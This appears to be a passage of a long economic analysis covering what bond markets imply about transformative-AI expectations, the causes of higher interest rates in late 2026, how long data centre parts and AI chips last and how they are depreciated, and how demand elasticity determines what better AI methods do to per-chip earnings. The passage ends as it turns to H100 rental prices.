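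Andrews and Farboodi concede that the numbers may seem surprisingly large and that the model is restrictive. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from the data how investors expect it to affect growth. They define transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or existential risk, and don't specify a growth rate. Bond prices could react to AI news even if investors expected only a modest effect on the economy. Nvidia's share price also showed little systematic reaction to the same releases, which is awkward because a major surprise about AI ought to affect the company that sells the chips.

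The type of model may matter too. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) built on an early version of the study. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Why faster growth might not raise rates

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as if one average person owned everything. If AI's gains went to a few people, average consumption could rise sharply while most people's fell. With impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1, people who expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca in which such people set the price of safe bonds, so AI raises growth but lowers interest rates. In another model, by Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to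 wealthy households that save a larger share of their income, which also lowers rates.

These models could explain why yields fell around releases that seemed to bring AGI closer, and they would fit Björkegren's result if investors thought open models spread the gains more widely. But unequal gains don't always lower rates. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of its labour they control, and competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%. The objection based on unequal gains also applies only to the growth half of Chow and colleagues' argument, because after extinction there would be no winners to save more.

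Uncertainty can lower rates as well. Suppose AI will either raise a worker's consumption by 30% next year or cut it by 20%, with equal probability. Average growth is 5%, so the basic formula gives a rate of 6%. But a dollar would be worth much more to the worker after the loss than after the gain. A bond that pays out in both cases is therefore good insurance against the loss, and the worker would hold it at an interest rate of about zero, given the same impatience and coefficient.

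The asset manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that precautionary saving and better public finances could lower real rates in the medium term, even if AI raises long-run growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, uncertainty about total consumption explains very little of the fall in yields. Uncertainty like the worker's could still have contributed, because the risk to one person's job can be large even when total consumption is fairly predictable.

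*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, supports PIMCO's point about public finances. It suggests that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US default and found no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

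Another difficulty is that growth can bring new things to buy as well as more of the old ones. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI research were expected to produce a treatment for ageing in 2045, a person could be much richer by then and still place a high value on every dollar saved. The formula's coefficient would then be smaller than past experience suggests, and 30% growth would raise rates by much less.

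Finally, investors may not expect transformative AI, or may expect it but not trade on it. A fund that was sure of explosive growth from 2035 could borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. It would make money only once other investors changed their minds, and it could run out of cash first. A bet on extinction is even harder to profit from, because the fund has to be paid before the event. Many people also plan only for futures in which they survive.

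The usual reply is that a few well-funded investors can move prices, and that households can affect them by saving less, without placing a bet. This reply is stronger for explosive growth than for extinction. If investors went from ruling out explosive growth to giving it a 50% chance, the bond in the earlier example would lose half its value, so anyone who foresaw the change could make a lot of money. The release study also makes it harder to argue that bond investors ignore AI altogether, though it doesn't show that they judge its long-run effects correctly.

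### Reading interest rates in late 2026

Borrowing costs rose sharply in 2026, but for many reasons. In September the Bank of England said that the conflict in the Middle East had pushed bond yields to levels not seen since 2008 by raising energy prices, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns*. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that by late November the Bank had raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years and expected British inflation to approach 5% in 2027. Some US policymakers were considering a half-point rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

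AI companies may also be pushing up interest rates by borrowing so much. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* as saying that the financing behind the AI boom might be large enough to be "contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates". The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. These companies compete for savings with governments, households and other firms, so lenders can charge all of them more.

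This was a change of emphasis from July, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found "little evidence" that AI borrowing was making it harder for others to raise money. Both statements could be true, since a government can still find lenders while paying a higher rate. The November wording is also cautious, with "might" and "contributing", so it would be wrong to attribute most of the rise to AI. Turkey's central bank likewise listed AI's financing needs alongside energy, inflation expectations and public debt as reasons for higher yields in rich countries, according to TRT Haber's *Merkez Bankası Finansal İstikrar Raporu yayımlandı* (2026).

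Heavy AI borrowing reflects optimism about AI, but much less than the Ramsey rule would require. A hyperscaler can sensibly borrow at 5% if it expects a data centre to earn 8%, and it could earn that in an economy growing at 2.5%. Rates then rise because companies want more money for investment, even if households save as much as before. By contrast, Chow and colleagues argue that rates rise because people want to save less.

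The causes should affect bonds in somewhat different ways:

| Cause of higher rates | Where the rise should appear | What else to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher expected inflation | Ordinary bonds much more than inflation-linked ones | A wider gap between the two yields |
| Tighter central bank policy | Mostly rates for the next few years | Little change in rates for distant years |
| AI borrowing | Real rates while the building boom lasts | More investment and large bond issues |
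| Government borrowing | Real rates, including long-term ones | Large deficits expected to continue |
| Expected explosive growth or extinction | Real rates for the years when investors expect it | Households saving less |

A forecaster should start with inflation-linked bonds, because their yields measure real interest rates. If the yield on an ordinary thirty-year bond rises from 4.5% to 5.5% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the real rate is still about 2.5%, and expected inflation explains the whole increase without transformative AI. If real rates have risen, the forecaster should then compare maturities. Central bank policy can't easily explain a higher real rate for the 2040s, although government debt can.

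The level of distant real rates is more informative than a rise in them, because the level limits how confident investors can be that transformation is coming. A rise alone would not show that they expect it. Under the assumptions in the first table, investors who gave explosive growth a 50% chance would demand a yield of about 5.4% on a thirty-year inflation-linked bond. A yield of half that would suggest that they don't share the AI Futures Project's timelines, that they don't think the AI it forecasts would bring explosive growth, or that they expect one of the offsetting effects described above.

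Higher real interest rates reduce the present value of a data centre's earnings, whatever caused the rates to rise. Servers that earn $1 billion a year after running costs for six years are worth $5.4 billion to a buyer who requires a real return of 3%, and $4.9 billion to one who requires 6%. Higher earnings might make up the difference if rates rose because investors expected an AI boom, but if oil prices and government debt were the cause, the owner would face the higher rate without the boom.

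## Estimating how long each part of a data centre lasts

A valuation based on six years of earnings depends on the equipment earning money for that long. People disagree about the life of AI equipment by a factor of two, and they often mean different things by "life". A chip's *physical life* ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its *accounting life* is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost. Its *economic life* ends when it costs more to run than it brings in, or when the owner could earn more by replacing it.

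A chip's accounting, economic and physical lives can differ by years. An owner could write a chip off over six years but replace it after four, while it still works, because a newer one would earn more in its place. The accounting life affects reported profit, but a buyer or lender needs to know the economic life.

### The parts and their costs

The best public evidence on costs comes from the companies' annual accounts. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's $204 billion of technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, according to the filing reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). The rest was data centre land, buildings and related assets. Meta's split was similar. Its land, buildings, servers and network assets cost $157 billion, of which 62% was servers and network assets, 35% buildings and 2% land (Meta, 2026). Meta's buildings include offices, so this is only a rough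 check. Amazon's accounts are less useful because its buildings include warehouses.

SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* gives prices that allow the equipment share to be split further. A server with Nvidia's H100 chips cost a typical hyperscaler about $190,000, and storage, networking and other items brought the total to $250,000. A GB200 NVL72, a rack of newer Nvidia chips, cost $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with the other items. Servers therefore make up nearly four-fifths of the cost of the equipment and a little under half of the cost of the whole site.

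Most of the lives in the table are accounting lives, because those are what companies publish. Amazon (2026) uses up to 40 years for buildings, 10 to 13 years for heavy equipment and 5 to 6 years for servers and networking equipment. The heavy equipment category probably includes generators and cooling plant as well as warehouse machinery.

| Part | Share of cost | Usual life | What could end it early |
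| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and permits | About 2% | Indefinite for land | Losing a permit |
| Grid connection | About 38%, together with the next two rows | Probably as long as the site | Limits on the power supply |
| Building | Included above | 25–40 years | A structure or layout unsuited to newer racks |
| Power and cooling | Included above | 10–13 years | Racks that need denser power or liquid cooling |
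| Networking and storage | 12–14% | 5–6 years | Chips that need faster links |
| Servers, including chips | 46–48% | 5–6 years | Newer chips that do more work with the same power |

The shares cover everything the companies own, old and new, so those for a particular AI site could differ considerably. Neither company gives separate costs for the grid connection, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. Anyone valuing a single site should ask its owner for these costs, because the parts could last for very different lengths of time.

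### How often chips break

Chips rarely fail permanently. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It has 448 Nvidia A100 chips and 608 newer H100s. Staff replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. At those rates, 2–5% of the chips would need replacing over six years.

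The H100 figure is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Delta's A100s averaged 51% utilisation and its H100s 41%, and a busy commercial data centre would probably use them more heavily. The study also can't show how quickly chips fail in their fifth or sixth year.

Temporary faults are far more common. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or about 33 per chip, but only four chips needed replacing. Many faults require someone to reset the chip or restart the server, and one memory error on an H100 took its server out of service for 19 hours. On average, servers were unavailable for nine or ten minutes a day.

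This difference explains a much more alarming number. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports that Meta found an annual failure rate of 9% while working on its Llama model. The figure likely comes from a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100s, described in 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Failures of chips and their memory interrupted the training 220 times, a rate of about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips. An interruption doesn't mean that a chip has died, though, and only three of all the incidents in those 54 days needed significant manual work.

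IBM has had more trouble with its AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% *a month* and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Repairs on that scale would be a serious running cost, although repaired servers return to service. Networks seem more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches had critical errors or crashed.

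*On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, points out that Microsoft's Azure scheduled its K80, P100 and P40 chips for retirement in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched them, and its V100s for retirement in 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. These ages count from launch, so a chip that Azure bought two years later would have been in use for two years less. They also don't show how much the chips were earning by the end. Still, they make it hard to argue that AI chips are physically worn out after three years.

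### What the companies assume

In the early 2020s, the big companies typically wrote off servers over three or four years. All have since lengthened that period (DSHR, 2025, *Depreciation*).

| Company | Accounting life of servers and networking | Latest change to server lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 5–6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5, January 2025 |
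| Alphabet | Generally 6 years for servers | Raised from 4, 2023 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | Raised from 4 to 6, 2022 |

Microsoft's range comes from its fiscal 2026 accounting policy, which Hudson Labs quotes in *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. A range that wide gives an outsider little idea of how long the company expects an AI server to last.

Meta added half a year to the assumed life of its equipment, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to the filing quoted by Hudson Labs. The change brought in no extra cash from customers, but the added income was about 4% of the $60.5 billion profit given in Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

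Amazon's cut had the opposite effect, adding $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and taking $1.0 billion off net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". A year earlier, it had lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six, which reduced depreciation by $3.2 billion.

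Meta and Amazon ended up with similar estimates, although critics often contrast their decisions. The changes took effect on the same day and went in opposite directions, but Meta now uses 5.5 years and Amazon uses five or six. Companies can also legitimately use different lives for the same chip. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the rules base an asset's life on how long the company itself expects to use it, and companies' plans can differ. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the gap in annual charges.

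### A $20 billion example

If the 60% share applied to OpenAI's $32 billion site in Abilene, the site would contain about $19 billion of servers and networking. Take $20 billion as a round number, with no resale value at the end. Spreading the cost evenly, which accountants call the straight-line method, gives these charges:

- over six years, $3.3 billion a year
- over five years, $4 billion a year
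- over three years, $6.7 billion a year

If the equipment earns $8 billion after running costs in its first year, the owner reports a profit before interest and tax of $4.7 billion with a six-year life but only $1.3 billion with a three-year life. The charges total $20 billion either way, so a longer life only delays them. A company that keeps buying more equipment every year can benefit from this delay for a long time.

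Even with the right number of years, the straight-line method can give the wrong value because it assumes that an asset loses value evenly. Chips usually earn most when they are new. Suppose the equipment works for six years and earns $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion in successive years, after running costs. A buyer who wants a return of 8% a year would value those earnings at about $20 billion at the start.

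| End of year | Value of remaining earnings | Accounts, six-year life | Accounts, three-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $13.5 billion | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 2 | $8.6 billion | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | $5.3 billion | $10.0 billion | 0 |
| 4 | $2.7 billion | $6.7 billion | 0 |
| 5 | $0.9 billion | $3.3 billion | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three years, the six-year accounts show the equipment at nearly twice its actual value, even though six years is the correct life. The three-year accounts are closer for the first two years, but after the third they show a value of zero for equipment that will earn another $6 billion. A front-loaded method, which charges more depreciation in the early years, would match the equipment's actual value better than either.

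The six-year accounts also show a loss from the fourth year on, because annual earnings of $3 billion don't cover the depreciation charge of $3.3 billion. The owner should still keep the equipment running, because the $20 billion is already spent and switching it off would only lose the $3 billion in earnings.

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes several meanings of a chip's value. *Value in use* is what the chip will earn for its present owner, *exit value* is what somebody else would pay for it, and *replacement value* is what it would cost to buy the same computing capability today. After two years, a company's chips might have a value in use of $8.6 billion, an exit value of $6 billion and a replacement value of $5 billion. A company deciding whether to keep its chips needs to know their value in use, while a lender who might have to seize and sell them needs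 to know their exit value.

Accounting rules correct an overstated value only in some cases. Under US rules, Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than the equipment's value in the accounts. The equipment in the example would fail this test after one year, when it would be expected to bring in another $16 billion but would be valued at $16.7 billion in the accounts. But companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable new servers can keep old ones from being written down.

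### Three years or six

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating equipment over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, he argues that Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years, so buying more of them does not justify assuming longer lives.

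The time between chip releases is, on its own, weak evidence of how long a chip lasts. Phone makers release a new model every year, but people don't throw away their phones every year. A new chip shortens an old one's economic life only if it makes the old one unprofitable to run or takes away a scarce resource the old one needs.

The possible understatement of depreciation has grown since Burry made his estimate. If the four biggest spenders put 60% of their 2026 capex into servers and networking, they would spend about $440 billion on this equipment that year. If they spent the same amount at the start of each year from 2026 to 2028, using three-year lives instead of five or six would add roughly $350–440 billion to depreciation over the period. Their accounts would be understating depreciation by that much only if three years is the right life.

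Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates offers better evidence for a three-year life. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his calculation that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. He counts an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a share of its purchase price.

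The three-year life counts the purchase price as a cost, which makes it too short for deciding when to switch a chip off. If $6,000 of the fourth year's costs were depreciation, the H100 would still earn $1,600 more than its other costs that year. Brightman's second-year figure also suggests that an early H100 could be an excellent investment, because SemiAnalysis's price for a fully equipped server comes to about $31,000 for each of its eight chips, less than that year's profit. His numbers are therefore strong evidence that earnings fall quickly, but weaker evidence that the chip is no longer worth running after three years.

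Estimates of resale value are in line with Brightman's. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told AFP that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. His estimate is consistent with either a short life or a long one in which most of the money comes early. In the $20 billion example, the equipment loses 74% of its value after three years and 86% after four, despite a six-year economic life.

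In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, Andy Jassy puts the life of chips, servers and networking gear at five to six years. Nvidia has defended a life of four to six years, mainly by arguing that chips move to less demanding work as they age, from training leading models to running finished ones and then to general scientific computing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

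These companies all gain from assuming long lives, but they have some reason to be realistic, because an over-optimistic estimate eventually produces a visible charge. Amazon recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related costs for equipment it retired early. Cooper thinks this is a useful check and finds the companies' estimates reasonable, but the check works slowly. If the owner in the example decided after two years that its equipment would last three years instead of six, it wouldn't correct the profits it had already reported. It would charge the remaining $13.3 billion in the third year, four times as much as in each of the first two.

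Cooper's own criticism is that US rules let a company use one life for equipment whose parts last for different lengths of time, whereas international rules require separate lives for significant parts. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right. For example, the $20 billion might consist of $12 billion of chips that last three years and $8 billion of racks, cables and power gear that last ten. The average life, weighted by cost, would be 5.8 years, so the owner could honestly choose six and charge $3.3 billion a year in depreciation. With separate lives, it would charge $4.8 billion a year for the first three years.

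Old chips have so far held their value better than many people predicted. In March 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that once its Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. In October 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing capacity was still scarce, according to Feeley. Neither is neutral, since Huang was promoting a new product and Meta owns a very large number of H100s. But rental prices, which had fallen steeply by late 2025, can rise again in a shortage, and that lengthens a chip's economic life.

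A chip valuation that assumes a life of five or six years, with steeply falling earnings, fits this evidence better than one that assumes three years. Relying on earnings from the last two or three of those years would be unwise, because they depend on demand staying ahead of the supply of newer chips.

### When power is scarce

Mihir Kshirsagar argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that an old chip can be worth replacing even while it is still profitable. If a data centre is already using all the electricity it can get, each old chip takes power that a newer one could use to do more work, so the owner has to compare what each would earn per unit of power.

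Suppose the old chips in a full data centre bring in $5 million a year per megawatt and cost $1 million a year to run, leaving $4 million. New chips do three times as much work with the same power, so at the same prices they bring in $15 million. They cost $30 million per megawatt to buy, or about $7.5 million a year over five years with a return of 8%. After subtracting that and the same running costs, they leave about $6.5 million a year. The owner should replace the old chips, even though they still work and make money.

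If the new chips did only twice as much work, they would make $1.5 million, and the owner should keep the old ones. In this example, the owner breaks even when the new chips do two and a half times as much work. An owner with spare power could run both.

Whether the owner replaces the chips also depends on the price of AI work. If it halved, the old chips would still make $1.5 million a year, but new chips that did three times as much work would lose $1 million, so the owner would keep the old ones. Scarce power is therefore most likely to make owners replace chips early when demand for AI is high, which is also when the site is earning well. A lender whose loan is secured only on the old chips would benefit less from those earnings than the owner of the whole site.

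Kshirsagar cites an index on which Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient as the previous generation. A gain that large would justify replacing the H100s in almost any full data centre, but the figure probably depends heavily on what the chips are running. For now, companies seem to be adding new chips faster than they remove old ones. Amazon's cloud business added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. Its servers and networking equipment, measured by original cost, grew by 52% in 2025. Replacement should become more common if new power becomes harder to obtain while chips keep improving.

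Owners could sell the chips they remove to someone with spare power. Nvidia relies on this resale market when it argues that chips have long lives, but Kshirsagar doubts that the market is big enough. A buyer also needs cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies with all of these are often trying to get rid of old chips themselves.

He also describes a harder limit, at which a chip earns less than its electricity and cooling cost. In the example, prices would have to fall by 80% to reach it. Bitcoin mining machines can reach this limit quickly. DSHR cites an estimate that they stayed economic for only 16 months, while their owners were writing them off over five years. However, the Bitcoin network issues a fixed number of new coins, so an efficient new machine takes income directly from older ones. AI income has no fixed total, and cheaper AI work can attract more customers.

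### Do the buildings age as quickly?

Newer AI racks pack more chips into less space, so they need more power in the same area and often liquid cooling. DSHR says these needs have kept new AI systems out of older data centres, and Rajgopal adds that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. If every generation of chips needed a new building, the owner could lose the value of both the building and the chips every few years.

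The companies' accounts show the opposite trend. Microsoft extended the life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Jassy estimates that data centres last more than 30 years. Amazon has lengthened the life of some heavy equipment from 10 years to up to 13, but shortened the life of some servers.

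This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft based its change partly on its "operating history", most of which predates the current generation of liquid-cooled AI racks. The change will also keep more of Microsoft's future leases out of its reported capex, which management may welcome. Accountants generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the asset's life, and a 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that the company expected only a minimal benefit to its operating profit in the first year.

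The claim about buildings is most convincing for the equipment inside them. An old hall with 10 megawatts of power might have been designed for 1,000 racks that draw 10 kilowatts each. Eighty new racks that draw 125 kilowatts each could use the whole supply, though most of the floor would be empty. The owner would have to deliver enough power and cooling to those 80 places, which might require new pipes, pumps and power distribution, and perhaps stronger floors.

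Whether to refit the hall depends on how much a new one would cost and how soon it could open. If a new hall costs $12 million per megawatt and a refit costs $5 million, the refit is clearly better. Even a $13 million refit could be worth doing if a new site would have to wait several years for a grid connection. An owner who can't justify a refit can still use the hall for storage, ordinary cloud computing or older chips.

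DSHR expects the next few generations of chips to fit into today's most modern data centres, which would make new buildings less likely than old ones to become obsolete. A cautious valuation could assume the shell lasts 25 years or more, but include the cost of replacing much of the cooling and power distribution after about ten. It should value the land and the grid connection separately, because the site could still have a valuable power supply when the building needs replacing.

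## Calculating what better methods do to the value of existing chips

Whether replacing an old chip is profitable depends partly on the price of AI work, which better methods push down. If researchers find a way to get ten times as many answers from every installed chip, the owner of a data centre has ten times as much to sell, but so do its competitors, and the price of an answer falls. The chips could then earn twice as much as before or about a third as much, depending on how many more answers customers buy at the lower price.

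### From the price of output to earnings per chip

A chip's hourly earnings are the amount of AI output it produces in an hour multiplied by the price of that output. Developers usually charge for text by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word, for example $2 per million tokens.

The price elasticity of demand, written *e* here, is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, then:

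quantity bought = constant × price^(−e)

Rearranging gives the price at which customers will buy everything the chips produce:

price = another constant × quantity^(−1/e)

Now let a better method multiply each chip's output by *A*, while owners increase the number of chips by a factor of *H*. Total output is *A* × *H* times what it was, which multiplies the price by (A × H)^(−1/e). Each chip sells *A* times as much at that price, so the change in its earnings is:

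A × (A × H)^(−1/e) = A^(1 − 1/e) × H^(−1/e)

If methods improve tenfold and no chips are added, an elasticity of 1.5 means that the price falls by 78% and each chip earns about 2.15 times as much as before. At an elasticity of 0.7, the price falls by 96% and each chip earns only 0.37 times as much. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, where customers spend the same total whatever the price, so earnings don't change.

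People in the industry call the favourable case the *Jevons paradox*. Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) recounts how the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's coal consumption, because people kept finding new uses for cheaper power. But the paradox concerns total use. A mine owner could still lose money in a coal boom if enough other people opened mines, and chip owners face the same risk. If the number of chips triples while the tenfold improvement spreads, earnings per chip are about 1.04 times the old level at an elasticity of 1.5, and 0.08 times at 0.7.

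| Elasticity | Earnings per chip after a tenfold improvement (before = 1) | The same, with three times as many chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.04 |
| 2.0 | 3.16 | 1.83 |

When the elasticity is above one, the number of chips can grow by a factor of A^(e − 1) before earnings per chip fall back to their original level. For the tenfold improvement, that factor is 3.2 at an elasticity of 1.5 and 1.6 at an elasticity of 1.2.

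Higher earnings per chip also encourage that growth, because companies will order more chips until the extra earnings have gone, or until they run out of power or factories to make them. Supply doesn't shrink in the same way when earnings fall, because owners have already paid for their chips and will keep running them as long as they cover their running costs. So if demand is elastic, owners probably get a temporary gain, but if it isn't, their loss could last as long as the chips do.

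Running costs make profit swing proportionally more than revenue. In the earlier example of a data centre short of power, old chips brought in $5 million a year per megawatt and cost $1 million to run. The $4 million left over becomes $9.8 million if revenue rises to 2.15 times its old level, and $0.9 million if revenue falls to 0.37 of that level. At 0.08, the chips no longer cover their running costs, so the owner would switch them off. That would reduce total output and limit the fall in price.

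### Methods that need new hardware

Everything so far assumes a *hardware-neutral* improvement, which helps old and new chips equally. A *hardware-specific* improvement depends on new chips or a new data centre design. It might need more memory than old chips have, or faster links between chips.

Owners of old chips then sell the same output at a lower price. If new chips multiply total output by ten and the elasticity is 1.5, the price and an old chip's earnings both fall to 0.22 of their old level. In the megawatt example, revenue would drop from $5 million to $1.08 million, which barely covers the running costs. A higher elasticity reduces the loss, but even at an elasticity of 3, the old chip would earn less than half of what it did.

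Many real improvements help old chips somewhat and new ones more. A slightly more general formula covers these:

change in an old chip's earnings = gain in its own output × (growth in total output)^(−1/e)

At an elasticity of 1.5, an old chip that becomes three times as productive while total output rises tenfold earns 65% of what it did before. It would have to become 4.6 times as productive to keep its earnings unchanged.

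The same formula applies when one company keeps a method secret. Suppose a developer with 5% of the world's chips finds a tenfold improvement that could run on any chip. Total output rises by 45%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the price falls by 22%. The developer's chips earn 7.8 times as much as before. Other owners' chips earn 22% less, and those owners gain only if the method reaches them.

### What the model leaves out

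This is an illustrative model with one kind of output and one price. Real earnings could differ from its results for several reasons:

- Demand can grow even if the price doesn't fall, because better AI attracts customers who had no use for the old kind. If customers want twice as much at every price, earnings per chip rise by a further factor of 2^(1/e), or 1.6 at an elasticity of 1.5.
- Customers need time to respond. A price cut may hardly change what a hospital buys this month but persuade it to redesign its record-keeping over five years.
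- Developers use many chips for training, which they don't sell by the token. A cheaper training method might lead them to use fewer chips, or to train a bigger model on the same ones.
- Chip owners receive only part of what the customer pays. In a price war, developers might accept smaller margins and go on paying the same for chips.
- An owner who has let its chips on a five-year contract is protected from lower prices until the contract ends or the tenant can't pay.

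The first two make it hard to measure the elasticity, because use of AI has been growing for many reasons while its price has been falling.

### How much more customers buy

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen by a cumulative factor of about a thousand. Yet the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant, because they kept moving to better models. If they had all stayed with the models of 2023, a chip owner's revenue per token could have collapsed.

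Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from how demand responded to day-to-day price changes by companies that run the same AI model and compete for customers. The result was just above one. Some of a cheaper provider's new business comes from its rivals and adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. The researchers conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run. Three of the four work at least partly for Microsoft or Amazon, which would benefit from a higher elasticity, and this makes the finding a little more persuasive. The elasticity could still be much higher over several years.

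A cruder method compares growth in use with the fall in price. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use among American business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, grew 11.1-fold while their spending on AI grew 4.7-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by about 58%. If the lower price caused all the growth in use, the elasticity was 2.8. That estimate is too high, because better models and new customers surely caused some of the growth.

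The same calculation gives much lower figures for autumn 2026. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, while businesses' AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October, which implies an elasticity of about 1.1. For November, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a 39% fall in the average price and an 8% rise in spending, which gives 1.2. The calculation also treats growth in use from other causes as a response to price, so the true short-run elasticity could be below one.

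In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Spending on tokens rose by 42% in July, but growth then slowed abruptly to 1.5% in August and September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. In September, OpenAI halved the price of two of its models for outside developers, and Anthropic also made large cuts. Spending then grew by 8.9% in the month to 23 October.

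Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that the "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months. He thinks many tasks no longer benefit from smarter AI. Accounting, for example, might need a model with the equivalent of an IQ of 120, and a business has little reason to pay for 150. He added that new models could reverse the change.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that many developers use to reach different companies' models. Spending there is flat, and Kedrosky describes the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". But flat spending points to an elasticity of about one. If it were near zero, spending would be falling almost as fast as prices. The difference matters to chip owners because a hardware-neutral improvement leaves their earnings unchanged when the elasticity is one and eliminates most of them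 when it is near zero.

Demand has room to grow, because AI spending is uneven. Ramp found that the top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. But Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, doubts that every industry will reach the level of the top 1%, since a car dealership has less use for programming agents than a technology company does. Tunguz says Anthropic's sales have grown 13.6-fold, which supports the optimistic view, though one company can grow by taking customers from others.

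For the next year or two, an elasticity of 1.0 to 1.2 seems more reasonable than 1.5. In that range, the tenfold improvement combined with three times as many chips would cut earnings per chip to between a third and three-fifths of their old level, unless demand grew for other reasons.

### What it costs to rent an H100

Rental prices offer a partial test, because they should reflect what a chip can earn. Nvidia's H100 is the best chip to track, as it has been on the market since 2022 and now competes with two newer generations.

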